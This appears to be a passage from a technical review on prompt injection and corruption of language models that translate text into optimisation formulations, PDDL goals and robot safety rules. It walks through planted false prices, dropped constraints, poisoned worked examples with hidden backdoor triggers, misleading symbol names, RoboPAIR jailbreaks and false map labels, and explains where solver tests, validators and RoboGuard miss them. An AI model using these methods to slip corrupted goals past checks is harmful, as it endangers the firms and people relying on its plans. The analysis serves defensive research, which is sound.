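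*OPT-Engine* (2026) tested how well models handle changes to familiar optimisation problems. Altering the objective had a negligible effect on accuracy, while adding simple constraints lowered it for every class of problem. The tests involved no attack, but if the same holds for planted text, a model would formalise an attacker's objective about as competently as the user's own, and planted constraints less reliably.

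### Models that run but are wrong

Evidence on accidental errors is much better. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted a language model's failures on a set of industrial problems into code that failed or had no solution and code that ran but represented the wrong problem. The second group was larger. When they asked the model to review and correct its work over three rounds, it fixed 66.7% of the errors that the solver had reported but only 21.4% of those the solver had not.

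Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, measured the gap between feasible and correct answers on 190 retail stock-planning problems. Each problem has 10 to 30 interacting constraints, such as shelf life, storage space and delivery times. They counted an answer as correct if its optimal value was within 0.01% of the reference value. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that gave a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems and the correct answer for 0.5%, which is one problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. After ReLoop's checks and repairs, Claude's code ran for every problem but gave the correct answer for only 31.1%.

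These problems are deliberately hard, and newer models would probably do better. On a simpler benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time without the tool and 79.8% with it. But the repairs did far more to make code run than to make it correct, as one would expect of a process driven by error messages.

Automatic repair might let an attack succeed that would otherwise fail. In the previous section, B's false claim that A could supply only 300 tonnes failed because it left the purchasing problem with no solution. A tool with automatic repair would report to the language model that the 1,000-tonne requirement, the 300-tonne limit and the 60% rule conflict. If the model then dropped the 60% rule, the solver would buy 300 tonnes from A and 700 from B, and nobody would see the error message. Nobody seems to have tested this, but Lian and colleagues observed models inventing data values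 during repair and now block repairs that overwrite the data.

A faulty formulation can also return the correct total, as in the purchasing problem without its 800-tonne limits. *OptArgus* reports that specialists in operations research, the field that studies such problems, labelled 6,292 formulations that thirteen language models had written for 484 problems. Depending on the language model, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right optimal value still contained an error. One typical error was to turn "exactly two" into "at most two", which changes the answer only when a plan with fewer than two would be better.

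The specialists sorted the errors into 83 types: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. Only 92 formulations had a wrong objective, compared with 571 that had a constraint error and 1,126 that had a variable error, such as allowing fractions of a truck.

The detector is a group of language-model agents. A coordinator sends each case to specialist agents for objectives, variables, constraints and code, which compare the problem description, the formulation and the code with one another. The coordinator merges their findings into a short list, which may be empty. The developers compared the group with a single language-model call given the same material, and ran both on DeepSeek-V3.2.

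| Test | OptArgus | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 484 correct formulations | 14.7% | 51.7% |
| Right family of error named first, on 1,266 formulations with one planted error | 76.7% | 72.3% |
| Exact type of error named first, same formulations | 40.3% | 33.9% |
| F1 score on the 6,292 natural formulations | 0.617 | 0.521 |

The F1 score combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Dividing the work helped more with reducing false alarms than with finding errors. At a score of 0.617, many errors are still undetected or wrongly reported.

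The developers planted errors in the formulation and left the problem description correct. An injection changes the description, and the formulation then reflects that change. The detector can only check whether a formulation matches the description, so it would accept B's price of 53 and might flag a formulation that used 50.

### Testing a model by changing its numbers

Li and Hai's tests use a solver, not a language model, to reach a verdict. Each number in a problem is a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, an amount used per unit or a share of a total, and this role determines how the best plan can change when the number changes. For example, the best plan can never get worse when a capacity increases, or better when a requirement increases.

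Their system calls the language model twice. In the first call, the model lists every number in the text with its role, and the system checks that each listed number appears in the text. In the second, the model writes the formulation, referring to the listed numbers by name. A program can then change one number in the list, solve the problem again and compare the two answers.

The purchasing problem shows how this works. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the 60% rule, so that the correct plan is 800 tonnes from A and 200 from B for $50,400. Suppose the model reverses B's limit by accident and writes b ≥ 800 instead of b ≤ 800. The solver then buys 200 tonnes from A and 800 from B:

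50 × 200 + 52 × 800 = $51,600.

The program doesn't know the correct total, but the list gives 800 as B's capacity, so it raises the figure to 900 and solves again. The reversed constraint now forces the firm to buy 900 tonnes from B:

50 × 100 + 52 × 900 = $51,800.

The cost has risen by $200 because a supplier can deliver more. That is impossible in a correct model, so the program reports an error and identifies B's capacity as the place to check. In the correct model, the same change leaves the cost at $50,400.

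Other tests use different changes. Making a supplier's price enormous must give the same total as banning that supplier, provided the firm can meet its requirements without it. If the objective contains only costs, setting every requirement to zero must bring the total to zero. And if two suppliers have the same role in the problem, swapping all their numbers must not change the total.

Li and Hai prove that a model that uses every number in its listed role passes all of these tests, so in theory there are no false alarms. ReLoop's earlier test has no such guarantee. It cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and treats the constraint as missing if the total changes by less than 5%. This gives a false alarm whenever the constraint is present but the capacity doesn't matter to the best plan. For example, if the account fee for C, the third supplier from the previous section, really is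 $1,500, the best plan buys nothing from C. Cutting C's capacity then changes nothing, so the test reports the constraint as missing even though the model includes it. Li and Hai prove that changing the 5% threshold can't solve this.

The experiment used 326 correct models from the NL4Opt word problems and 6,947 altered copies, each with a single change. The paper's own tests flagged none of the originals, while its version of the ReLoop test flagged 54.9% of them. The paper's own tests caught 56.1% of the core errors, which were reversed or missing constraints, swapped limits, dropped objective terms, and maximising instead of minimising. A full set of tests took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per model.

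The new tests also caught some errors that leave the optimal value unchanged. In one set of 5,545 altered models, 1,321 still had the correct optimal value. Comparing that value with an answer key would have missed all 1,321, while the new tests caught 40.4% of them.

Most of these figures depend on the tester having a trusted reference formulation that shows which constraints should exist. A firm using such a tool on a new problem has no such reference, so Li and Hai ran the tests again with only the generated model and its list of numbers.

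| Change | Caught with a reference formulation | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Dropped objective term | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Coefficient typed into the code instead of taken from the list | 38.8% | 38.8% |

The share of missing constraints caught fell to zero because the tests that find them need information about which constraints should be there. Across all eleven kinds of change, the share caught fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, still with no false alarms.

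A language model caught more errors than the solver-based tests but also raised some false alarms. On a smaller sample, Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge each optimisation model five times and took the majority view. It flagged 93.2% of the altered models and 11.7% of the correct ones, while the solver-based tests flagged 47.7% of the altered models and none of the correct ones. Li and Hai suggest acting on the proved errors first and treating the language model's judgements as advice.

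### What the tests provably miss

No test of this kind detects that the whole objective has been multiplied by a positive number, but that change is harmless, as the previous section explained. These tests also miss an added constraint that does not affect the best plan at any of the values tested. Such a constraint would not help an attacker who wants to change today's order, but one that takes effect only on much larger orders could go unnoticed in a model that the firm reuses.

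The tests can also miss a third kind of error, in which the model always multiplies a single number by the same wrong factor, for example by confusing kilograms with tonnes. Every test that changes one number at a time will miss this, because a cost that is ten times too high still rises and falls as a cost should. Only the swap test can catch it, because it compares one supplier's numbers with another's. In the experiment, the tests caught 38.8% of tenfold errors, nearly all through swaps.

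### The same tests against an attacker

The tests define a correct optimisation model as one that agrees with a list of numbers and their roles, which a language model draws up from the text. If B's quotation in that text falsely gives A's new price as $53, the list records $53 as A's cost and the formulation uses it. Li and Hai prove that a model which agrees with its list passes every test, so a model that agrees with a list containing B's false price also passes.

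A swap test illustrates this. With the 60% rule back in place, the corrupted objective is 53a + 52b, and the solver's solution is to buy 400 tonnes from A and 600 from B for $52,400. The 53 could have entered the objective in at least two ways.

In the first, the list correctly gives A's price as 50, but the language model typed 53 into the code by mistake. (Li and Hai's format does not allow this, but ordinary solver code does.) The program swaps the suppliers' numbers, so A's price becomes 52 and B's becomes 50. The code still uses 53 for A, so the solver minimises 53a + 50b and returns a total of 53 × 400 + 50 × 600 = $51,200. The total should have stayed at $52,400, so the test reports an error.

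In the second case, the 53 in the list came from B's sentence. After the swap, A's price is 52 and B's is 53, so the solver buys 600 tonnes from A and 400 from B. The total is 52 × 600 + 53 × 400 = $52,400, the same as before, and the model passes. The formula is the same in both cases, but the test detects only the accident, because the list and the code disagree there and agree in the attack.

The tests can therefore catch an attacker's edit only if it changes the formulation and leaves the list alone:

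| Edit | Text changes both the list and the formulation | Text changes only the formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective edit: maximise instead of minimise | Passes | Always caught |
| Objective edit: remove a cost | Passes | Caught in about a fifth of trials |
| Constraint edit: reverse a limit | Passes | Caught in about half of trials |
| Constraint edit: remove a limit | Passes | Missed by the tests |
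| Data edit: change a price | Passes | Caught in about two fifths of trials |

The rates in the last column come from the accidental errors that Li and Hai created, tested without a reference formulation, so they are only a rough guide to attacks. Their system also rejects any formulation that leaves out a number in the list. This check would catch a 600-tonne limit that was still in the list but missing from the formulation. But it exempts percentages, so the 60% rule could still be dropped without being caught.

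The same safeguard can help the attacker. Suppose the list includes a $3 surcharge for A, and on the second call the language model correctly treats it as untrustworthy and leaves it out. The system would reject the correct formulation for omitting a listed number.

Both calls use the same description, so a false sentence in a quotation will usually affect both. In a tool like Roy's, however, a poisoned retrieved example could affect the formulation but not the list, if the list came from the user's problem alone. An altered example that led the model to reverse limits would then have about an even chance of being detected. One that led it to leave out percentage limits would probably go undetected.

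A trusted reference formulation would help more. A firm that buys the same material every month could have a specialist approve the formulation once and let later documents supply only the numbers, much as OptiGuide does. Suppose the approved version limits each supplier to 600 tonnes, and a planted sentence causes the language model to omit that limit. The program then sets A's limit to zero. Under the approved formulation, B's 600 tonnes can't meet the need for 1,000, so no plan exists. The corrupted formulation still returns a plan, which proves that the limit is missing. In the experiment, this approach caught all 270 missing constraints for which the reference formulation guaranteed such a contradiction. The false price would still pass, because the firm has to take each month's prices from the documents.

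### Logical checks and test plans

*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses proof instead of sampled numbers. It relies on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for a plan that the code allows and the written mathematics forbids, or the reverse. If the mathematics contains the 60% rule and the code does not, it might return the plan of 800 tonnes from A and 200 from B. If no such plan exists, the two versions permit exactly the same plans. Similar checks compare their objectives.

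On 3,034 problems, ORSMT raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that both matched and had the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. So with ORSMT, 48% of outputs had matching mathematics and code but a wrong answer, even with no attacker involved.

ORSMT can also check the mathematics and the code against requirements drawn from the source text, which reveals a rule that both have left out. But if someone plants a sentence saying that the 60% rule does not apply, the requirements will probably include that exception. ORSMT links each requirement to the passage that supports it, so a reviewer could find that an exception to the firm's own policy came from a supplier's quotation.

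Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, test the constraints one at a time with ready-made plans. They call this "constraint injection", which is unrelated to prompt injection. They check whether the code rejects plans that obey every rule or accepts plans that break exactly one. They developed the method for vehicle routing, where a plan must respect many interlocking limits on loads, times and routes. They also used the tests to train a small model, which then solved 93% of a benchmark covering 21 kinds of routing problem.

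The purchasing firm's code should accept a plan to buy 500 tonnes from each supplier. It should reject a plan to buy 700 from A and 300 from B, which breaks only the 60% rule. An employee who knows the policy could write down both plans before opening the quotations, so that nothing in a supplier's document could change the expected results. These tests would catch a lost or reversed rule but not the false surcharge, because the price does not affect whether a plan obeys the rules.

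## Planning goals written in PDDL

A PDDL goal is usually a short list of facts that must be true when the plan ends, so adding, removing or changing one fact can make a robot do a different task. Standard plan-checking software tests a plan against whatever goal the file contains, so a plan for an altered goal can still pass.

### A parcel that must stay cold

In this fictional example, a hospital robot has to take parcel 1, which contains vaccines, from the pharmacy to the ward and keep it cold. Parcel 2 should stay in the pharmacy. A specialist has written a domain file with three actions:

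- pack: put a parcel in a cool box
- carry-boxed: take a boxed parcel from one room to another
- carry: take an unboxed parcel from one room to another, which makes it warm

To keep the example short, the file omits the robot's position. A language model reads the request and the delivery paperwork, then writes the goal. The table shows the correct goal and three corrupted versions.

| Version | Facts in the goal | Shortest plan | Result |
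|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (at parcel1 ward) (cold parcel1) | Pack parcel 1, carry it boxed to the ward | The vaccines arrive cold |
| Condition dropped | (at parcel1 ward) | Carry parcel 1 to the ward | The vaccines arrive warm |
| Object swapped | (at parcel2 ward) (cold parcel1) | Carry parcel 2 to the ward | The ward gets the wrong parcel |
| Condition added | (at parcel1 ward) (cold parcel1) (at parcel2 loading-bay) | Pack parcel 1, carry it boxed to the ward, carry parcel 2 to the loading bay | The vaccines arrive cold, and an outsider can collect parcel 2 |

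All three changes edit the objective. The planted text need not mention goals. For example, a false note in the paperwork about how to store the vaccines might be enough to make the model drop the second fact.

Even the correct goal doesn't quite express "stay cold". Under the standard definition, given in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a plan succeeds if its final state includes every fact in the goal, so (cold parcel1) only has to be true at the end. That is enough here because no action makes a warm parcel cold again. If the file had an action for chilling parcels in a fridge on the ward, the planner could let the vaccines get warm on the way and chill them on arrival.

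### What a plan validator checks

A plan validator, such as the widely used VAL, reads the domain file, the problem file and the plan. It applies the actions in order from the initial state, checking that each action's preconditions hold. Then it checks that the final state includes every fact in the goal.

In the version with the dropped condition, both parcels start in the pharmacy and parcel 1 is cold. The robot may carry parcel 1 unboxed, since that action requires only that the parcel be in the room. Afterwards parcel 1 is in the ward and no longer cold. The goal in the file requires only that it be in the ward, so the validator reports a valid plan. The plans for the other two corrupted goals pass in the same way.

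Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built a system that checks each problem file in stages. A parser checks the syntax, another program compares the file with the domain file, a planner looks for a plan, and VAL validates any plan it finds. In every run they report, the share of problems with a valid plan equals the share that the planner solved, so VAL rejected no plans and only confirmed the validity that a sound planner already guarantees.

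A validator is more useful when it checks plans against a goal from a trusted source. The plan that delivers warm vaccines fails against the correct goal, as does the plan that delivers parcel 2. But the plan with the extra trip to the loading bay still passes, because a goal lists what must be true and permits everything else. Rosa and colleagues suggest, as future work, testing whether plans transfer between two versions of a problem. Such a test would have to run in both directions to detect the added condition. The correct plan leaves parcel 2 in the pharmacy, so it fails the goal with that condition. A hospital would have a trusted goal only for routine deliveries, as with the reference formulations for optimisation models.

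The last check in their system is a language model, called the critic, that compares the problem file with the original description. The researchers examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven files they judged unfaithful to the description and rejected eight of the 17 they judged faithful. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. A stronger critic would probably do better, but like the OptArgus detector, it could still accept a corrupted goal that matched the attacker's text.

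### How often models get goals right

In 2024, language models often wrote goals that a planner could solve but that were wrong. Zuo and colleagues gave models descriptions of tasks such as stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of GPT-4o's problem files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Some of the errors were formalities, because the models kept adding object types that the domain files for blocks and balls did not use.

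Newer models get almost all of these tasks right. Rosa and colleagues tested three models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, allowing up to two rounds of repair. GPT-4.1-mini wrote an equivalent problem 27% of the time, or 42% with a worked example in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 93% without the example and 98% with it, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% in both conditions.

They also tried problems that involve quantities and durations. Files from the two stronger models passed all the checks at least 93% of the time but matched the reference file exactly only 7% to 25% of the time. A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description, so these figures don't give the true error rate, but they do show that passing the checks is weak evidence that a file matches the reference.

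Those descriptions were fairly formal, but Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that employees of a game-testing company had written in their own words. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. The set had 90 goals across eight domains, including strategy games and a shooter. PDDL could express 45 of them using the domain file provided, and the correct response to each of the other 45 was to explain that the goal could not be expressed.

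| Model | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

A false positive is a goal written for a request that PDDL could not express, and a false negative is a refusal to translate a request that it could. Apart from these errors and one answer with invalid syntax, each model wrote at most two wrong goals for the 45 expressible requests. These models, all from 2025, therefore seldom misread a request that PDDL could express. Most of the errors that could go unnoticed were false positives.

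One such request was to destroy the enemy's base within 30 minutes, in a domain that tracked resources, research and buildings. A model that wrote a goal for destroying the base but left out the time limit would be dropping a condition, as in the parcel example. An early version of the prompt often produced false positives, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

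Another request, for an army of five tanks, was deliberately ambiguous, and the right response was to point out the ambiguity. An attacker could probably choose the meaning of such a request by planting a definition of "tank" in a document the model reads. The model would then have less reason to refuse.

Small open models do much worse without special training. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NL-PDDL-Bench, a benchmark covering 13 domains, and tested models on 1,000 of its problems.

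| Model | Stage | Valid syntax | Solvable, among those with valid syntax | Plan agrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 76.3% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on the benchmark | 85.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained, with planner feedback | 84.9% | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 82.1% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained, with planner feedback | 82.7% | 78.9% | 79.7% |

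Training helped far more than feedback. The feedback comes from failures to parse or solve a file, such as a missing road between two places, and leaving the cold condition out of the goal causes no such failure. Part of the training teaches the model to prefer the reference file to altered files that have no plan or a much worse one. A file without the cold condition would probably not count as a bad example here either, because dropping the condition makes the plan shorter.

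### Telling an attack from a mistake

In the game-testing study, roughly 4% of each model's answers were wrong goals that might have gone unnoticed. Suppose a firm's model makes such mistakes in 4% of the 1,000 goals it writes each month, and an attacker corrupts one more. There would then be 40 accidental errors and one attack, so a wrong goal found by a reviewer would have a 1 in 41 chance of being deliberate. The sensible reaction would be to correct the goal and move on. If the error rate were 0.4%, there would be four accidental errors and one attack, and the chance would be 1 in 5.

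Counting errors doesn't help much at the higher rate. If the mistakes are independent, a monthly total that averages 40 typically varies by about six in either direction, so a few extra wrong goals would not stand out. They would be easier to notice if the total averaged four, because it would typically vary by only about two.

More accurate translation therefore makes an attack easier to recognise once someone has found the wrong goal. But it may also lead people to review fewer goals, and then nobody would find the wrong one.

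A better clue is who gains from the errors. Accidental errors should not consistently favour one supplier or recipient, whereas an attacker usually wants a particular result. A firm that recorded each wrong goal and the documents it was based on could look for such a pattern, although a single attack would not produce one.

### Names that mislead a model but not a planner

Misleading names in a planning file can also make a language model fail to plan. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) built Symbolic-Swapper, which replaces the names of actions, objects and facts with misleading ones consistently throughout a task and changes nothing else. They trained a small language model to invent the names, rewarding it whenever another model failed to plan with them, and then tested the names on models not used in the training.

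Success fell by more than 70% in the worst cases, but the effect varied greatly. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Method | Original names | Random words | Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Write the whole plan at once | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | Formalise the problem first | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Go to an object | Choose one action at a time, with feedback | 100% | 99% | 92% |
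| Stack blocks | Write the whole plan at once | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Stack blocks | Formalise the problem first | 72% | 36% | 30% |

A symbolic planner treats names as labels, so consistent renaming does not affect it. Obadinma and Zhu used a symbolic solver to confirm that each renamed task still had a solution. Their attack is untargeted, meaning that it aims for any failure rather than a plan the attacker has chosen. Because renaming does not change the goal's meaning, the experiment measures how often models fail to reach the goal, not how often an attacker can change it. A program that checks the plan detects these failures.

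The rows in which the model formalises the problem first come closest to extraction. In the door task, however, the model had only a program for testing plans, not a solver. In the block task it had a solver, but random words did nearly as much damage as the optimised names. The success rates also don't show whether a failed attempt produced an unsolvable problem or a solvable problem with a different meaning.

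We can therefore only infer how misleading names would affect a translated goal. A planner never uses the meaning of a name, but a translator relies on it to match the user's words to the symbols in the file. Suppose the hospital's domain file also records whether a parcel is sealed, and an attacker swaps the names "cold" and "sealed" throughout the file. The planner's problem is unchanged. But a language model asked to keep parcel 1 cold may still write (cold parcel1), which now means that the parcel is sealed. If carrying a parcel doesn't break its seal, the planner will send the vaccines unboxed. The text of the goal would be identical to the correct one, so a reviewer who read only the goal would find nothing wrong.

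A careful model might notice the swap, because carrying a parcel unboxed would now appear to unseal it. When Obadinma and Zhu asked o4-mini to work out what the names in the go-to-object task meant, it recovered 82% of the meanings, and planning with the recovered names raised its success rate from 60% to 98%. In the block task it recovered only about half, and success rose from 40% to 64%. Asking a model to explain each symbol before it writes a goal might therefore be a useful precaution.

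To swap names throughout a domain file, an attacker needs write access to the file or to software that rewrites it before it reaches the model. Planted text does not normally provide that access. Object names are more exposed, because the names of rooms, products and customers often come from databases that outsiders help fill in.

### Poisoned worked examples

An attacker may also be able to alter the worked examples in the prompt. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied robots that run code written by a language model, mostly GPT-3.5-turbo. By default they poisoned half of the worked examples. One language model revised the wording of the examples over 20 rounds, and another judged the results.

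The attack needed two triggers. The first, a common word in the user's request such as "slowly", led the model to write code that called a function with a harmless-sounding name. The attacker had already installed this function on the robot, and it misbehaved only when the second trigger, a particular object, appeared in the camera's view. Installing the function requires more access than planted text alone would give.

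In a simulated home, the robot carried out the attacker's action in 82.5% of trials with both triggers present. Without the trigger word, the model wrote the harmful code in 7.5% of cases. Success on ordinary tasks fell only from 18% to 16%. On a robot-arm benchmark, the attack worked 83.3% of the time. In tests on a closed road, a real self-driving vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the trigger object present and in none without it.

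Defences did little to stop the attack. Adding as many as eight clean examples lowered its success rate on an image-reasoning task only from 95.2% to 80.6%. A tool that selected the most relevant examples still selected many poisoned ones. Five Python developers reviewed 20 of the generated programs and found nothing suspicious, understandably, since the harmful part was inside a function that users could not see.

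The later attacks that Obadinma and Zhu list include 2025 studies that made agents repeat actions or perform irrelevant ones, trained a model to manipulate a web agent, and jailbroke robots. Worked examples remain a normal part of writing PDDL with language models, and they still influence strong models. In tests by Rosa and colleagues on problems from three planning domains, including logistics, a single example raised GPT-5.5's rate of exact matches with the reference from 67% to 98%. The model seems to learn a domain's conventions from the example, as their prompt instructs.

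A PDDL goal can't call a hidden function, so the 2024 attack would not carry over directly. The model could still copy an omission from its examples, as Roy's retrieval tool might. If every example goal for an urgent delivery left out the cold condition, the model might also leave it out of the goal for the next urgent parcel, even if the user's request and all the paperwork were genuine. A specialist could catch this by comparing each example's goal with its description before the examples are used.

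## RoboGuard: a robot's safety rules written in temporal logic

In the parcel example, the language model that wrote the goal also read the untrusted paperwork. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safety system in which a separate language model writes the robot's safety constraints without ever seeing the user's request. The paper reports that RoboGuard stopped nearly all attempts to make a robot do harm. But the separate model still reads a map of the robot's surroundings, and false information in the map could change the constraints it writes.

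### How RoboGuard checks a plan

The robot's planner is a language model that turns the user's request into a list of actions, such as going to a room or inspecting an object. RoboGuard decides whether the robot may carry out that list.

1. Before the robot starts work, a system designer writes a few safety rules in English and describes the actions the robot can take.
2. As the robot moves around, its software maintains a map of regions, objects and the connections between them, and supplies this map as text.
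3. The separate language model, which the paper calls the "root-of-trust" model, reads the rules, the actions and the map. It reasons about each rule in turn and writes LTL constraints that apply the rule to this particular place.
4. RoboGuard joins the constraints with "and" into one formula, then converts the formula into an automaton. An automaton is a set of states, with a rule for how each action moves it from one state to another. Some of the states are accepting, which means that the actions so far satisfy the formula.
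5. RoboGuard feeds the planned actions into the automaton in order. If the last state is accepting, the robot may carry out the plan.
6. If the last state is not accepting, RoboGuard returns the safety formula in place of the plan, so that whatever the robot does instead has to obey the rules.

Ravichandran and colleagues say the resulting plan follows the original as closely as the rules allow, but the algorithm in their paper keeps either the whole plan or none of it.

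The paper's smallest example has two regions and one action, goto. If the map shows a person in region 2 and one of the rules is to harm nobody, the model might write G ¬goto(region_2), meaning "never go to region 2". The automaton for this formula has two states, "kept" and "broken", and only "kept" is accepting. Going to region 1 leaves the automaton in "kept", while going to region 2 moves it permanently to "broken". A plan to visit region 1 therefore passes, but a plan to visit region 2 and then region 1 fails, even though the robot would finish in a permitted place.

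### The experiments

In these tests the attacker writes the user's request, so the attacks are jailbreaks. This departs from the usual assumption that the attacker can't change the request.

Ravichandran and colleagues used a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, with a planner called SPINE. Both the planner and the root-of-trust model ran on GPT-4o. The three safety rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The researchers tested seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a person, and requested each in ten ways. The simulations used maps the robot had made of a laboratory, an office floor and the outside of an office park, with regions and objects added or removed at random. This gave 210 trials for each attack.

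The simplest attack made the harmful request directly, and another wrapped it in a fictional story. The third, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to rewrite the request repeatedly while a second scores the planner's replies. Four further versions of RoboPAIR, given different amounts of information about RoboGuard, attacked the robot while RoboGuard was running.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
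|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, shown RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, shown the decisions and the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, shown the decisions and the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, shown all of these | – | 5.2% |

The robot completed every safe task, such as finding somewhere to sit, with and without RoboGuard. In tests on the physical robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. In one of these trials, the request was to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, the model wrote a new constraint that kept the robot away.

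In the paper's best-informed attack, RoboPAIR had only the map and RoboGuard's formulas and reasoning, which raised its success rate from 2.5% to 5.2%. The paper calls this attacker "white-box", a term that often implies more access. For example, the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who also has the language model's internal weights.

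A different research group found weaker protection in a simulated home. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-4o 300 dangerous household instructions, involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and disguised them with five kinds of jailbreak. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the trials. Harm occurred in 23.9% of trials with RoboGuard and 47.7% with no guard. This fall of 24 percentage points is larger than the share of trials in which RoboGuard intervened, so something other than its interventions must explain part of it. The household agent had 17 skills for handling objects, whereas the Jackal mostly moved around and inspected things, so a ban on entering certain places would have protected people less well in the home.

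### What the theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always provides a plan that satisfies the safety formula, whatever the planner proposes. Like a sound planner's guarantee, this holds even if the formula lacks an important constraint. They acknowledge that safety depends on whether the formula matches the designer's idea of what is safe.

Every failure in the experiments therefore came from extraction. The model sometimes missed constraints that involved the order of events or a less obvious use of an object. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the model wrote its formulas without reasoning first, the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks in the office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably miss fewer constraints.

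Even a perfect safety formula would not stop missions that are safe but unauthorised, which are the subject of *AuthGuard-R* (2026).

### False labels on the map

The root-of-trust model doesn't receive the user's prompt, but it has to rely on the map. On the physical robot, an object detector names the objects in the camera's view, and those names become labels on the map. The planner can also query a vision-language model about an object, and the answer can update the map. Text on a sign could therefore reach the root-of-trust model through the map.

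The formulas depend heavily on the map's labels. In one of the paper's examples, the map contained a region named construction_1, and the model banned the robot from it because construction zones are hazardous. The model's instructions tell it not to infer much from generic names such as ground_1. If an attacker's false information caused the mapping software to label the construction zone ground_7, the model would have no reason to write the ban. The change to the map data would leave the formula without that constraint. The automaton would then accept a plan to drive through the zone, even though the theorem would still hold.

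Ravichandran and colleagues did not test false labels. Some of their attackers could read the map, but none could change it, and although the environment changed randomly between trials, the map still described it correctly. The paper states that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures, and that preventing this would take separate safeguards for perception.

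Other researchers have shown that false labels can get into a robot's map. In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a sticker with a word on it led a simulated household robot to store the wrong label for the sticker's location. Later steps used that label without rechecking it. In several trials, the robot explored elsewhere for a few seconds, then came back and tried to pick up the sticker. *SoK* describes a related attack, CHAI, in which a robot reads a misleading sign and treats it as an instruction.

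In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of false facts already present in the description of a robot's surroundings. They left the user's request unchanged and altered a few entries in the description, such as where an object was or what the robot could do with it. Compared with earlier attacks, this raised the rate at which planners adopted the attacker's goal by up to 89.32%, and the rate at which the robot achieved it by up to 43.69%. The second figure is lower partly because a plan based on false facts can fail, for instance when an object isn't where the description puts it.

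That study did not include RoboGuard. An attacker trying to disable one of its constraints would probably not face the same difficulty, because the false label only has to make the model leave out a line. The planner could still work from true facts about everything else.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from some of the same researchers, that doesn't need a map made in advance. A vision-language model infers safety rules directly from camera images. When it sees a wet-floor sign, for example, it marks the area around the sign as unsafe. The paper proves a bound on the probability that the robot enters an unsafe area, allowing for cases where the camera or the model fails to detect a hazard. The proof treats these failures as chance events with a known minimum detection rate. Someone who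 covers up the sign changes that rate, so the bound no longer applies.

### A small addition that weakens a rule

An attacker need not remove a rule to make it useless. Consider a robot that must never enter the laboratory, and suppose that a planted sentence in a building guide says the laboratory is closed to robots at night. A model that combines the two might write the second of these formulas instead of the first:

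- G ¬in_lab (never be in the laboratory)
- G (night → ¬in_lab) (whenever it is night, don't be in the laboratory)

The second formula permits more than the first, although it is longer and looks more careful. A robot that is never in the laboratory is never there at night, so every behaviour that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, but not vice versa.

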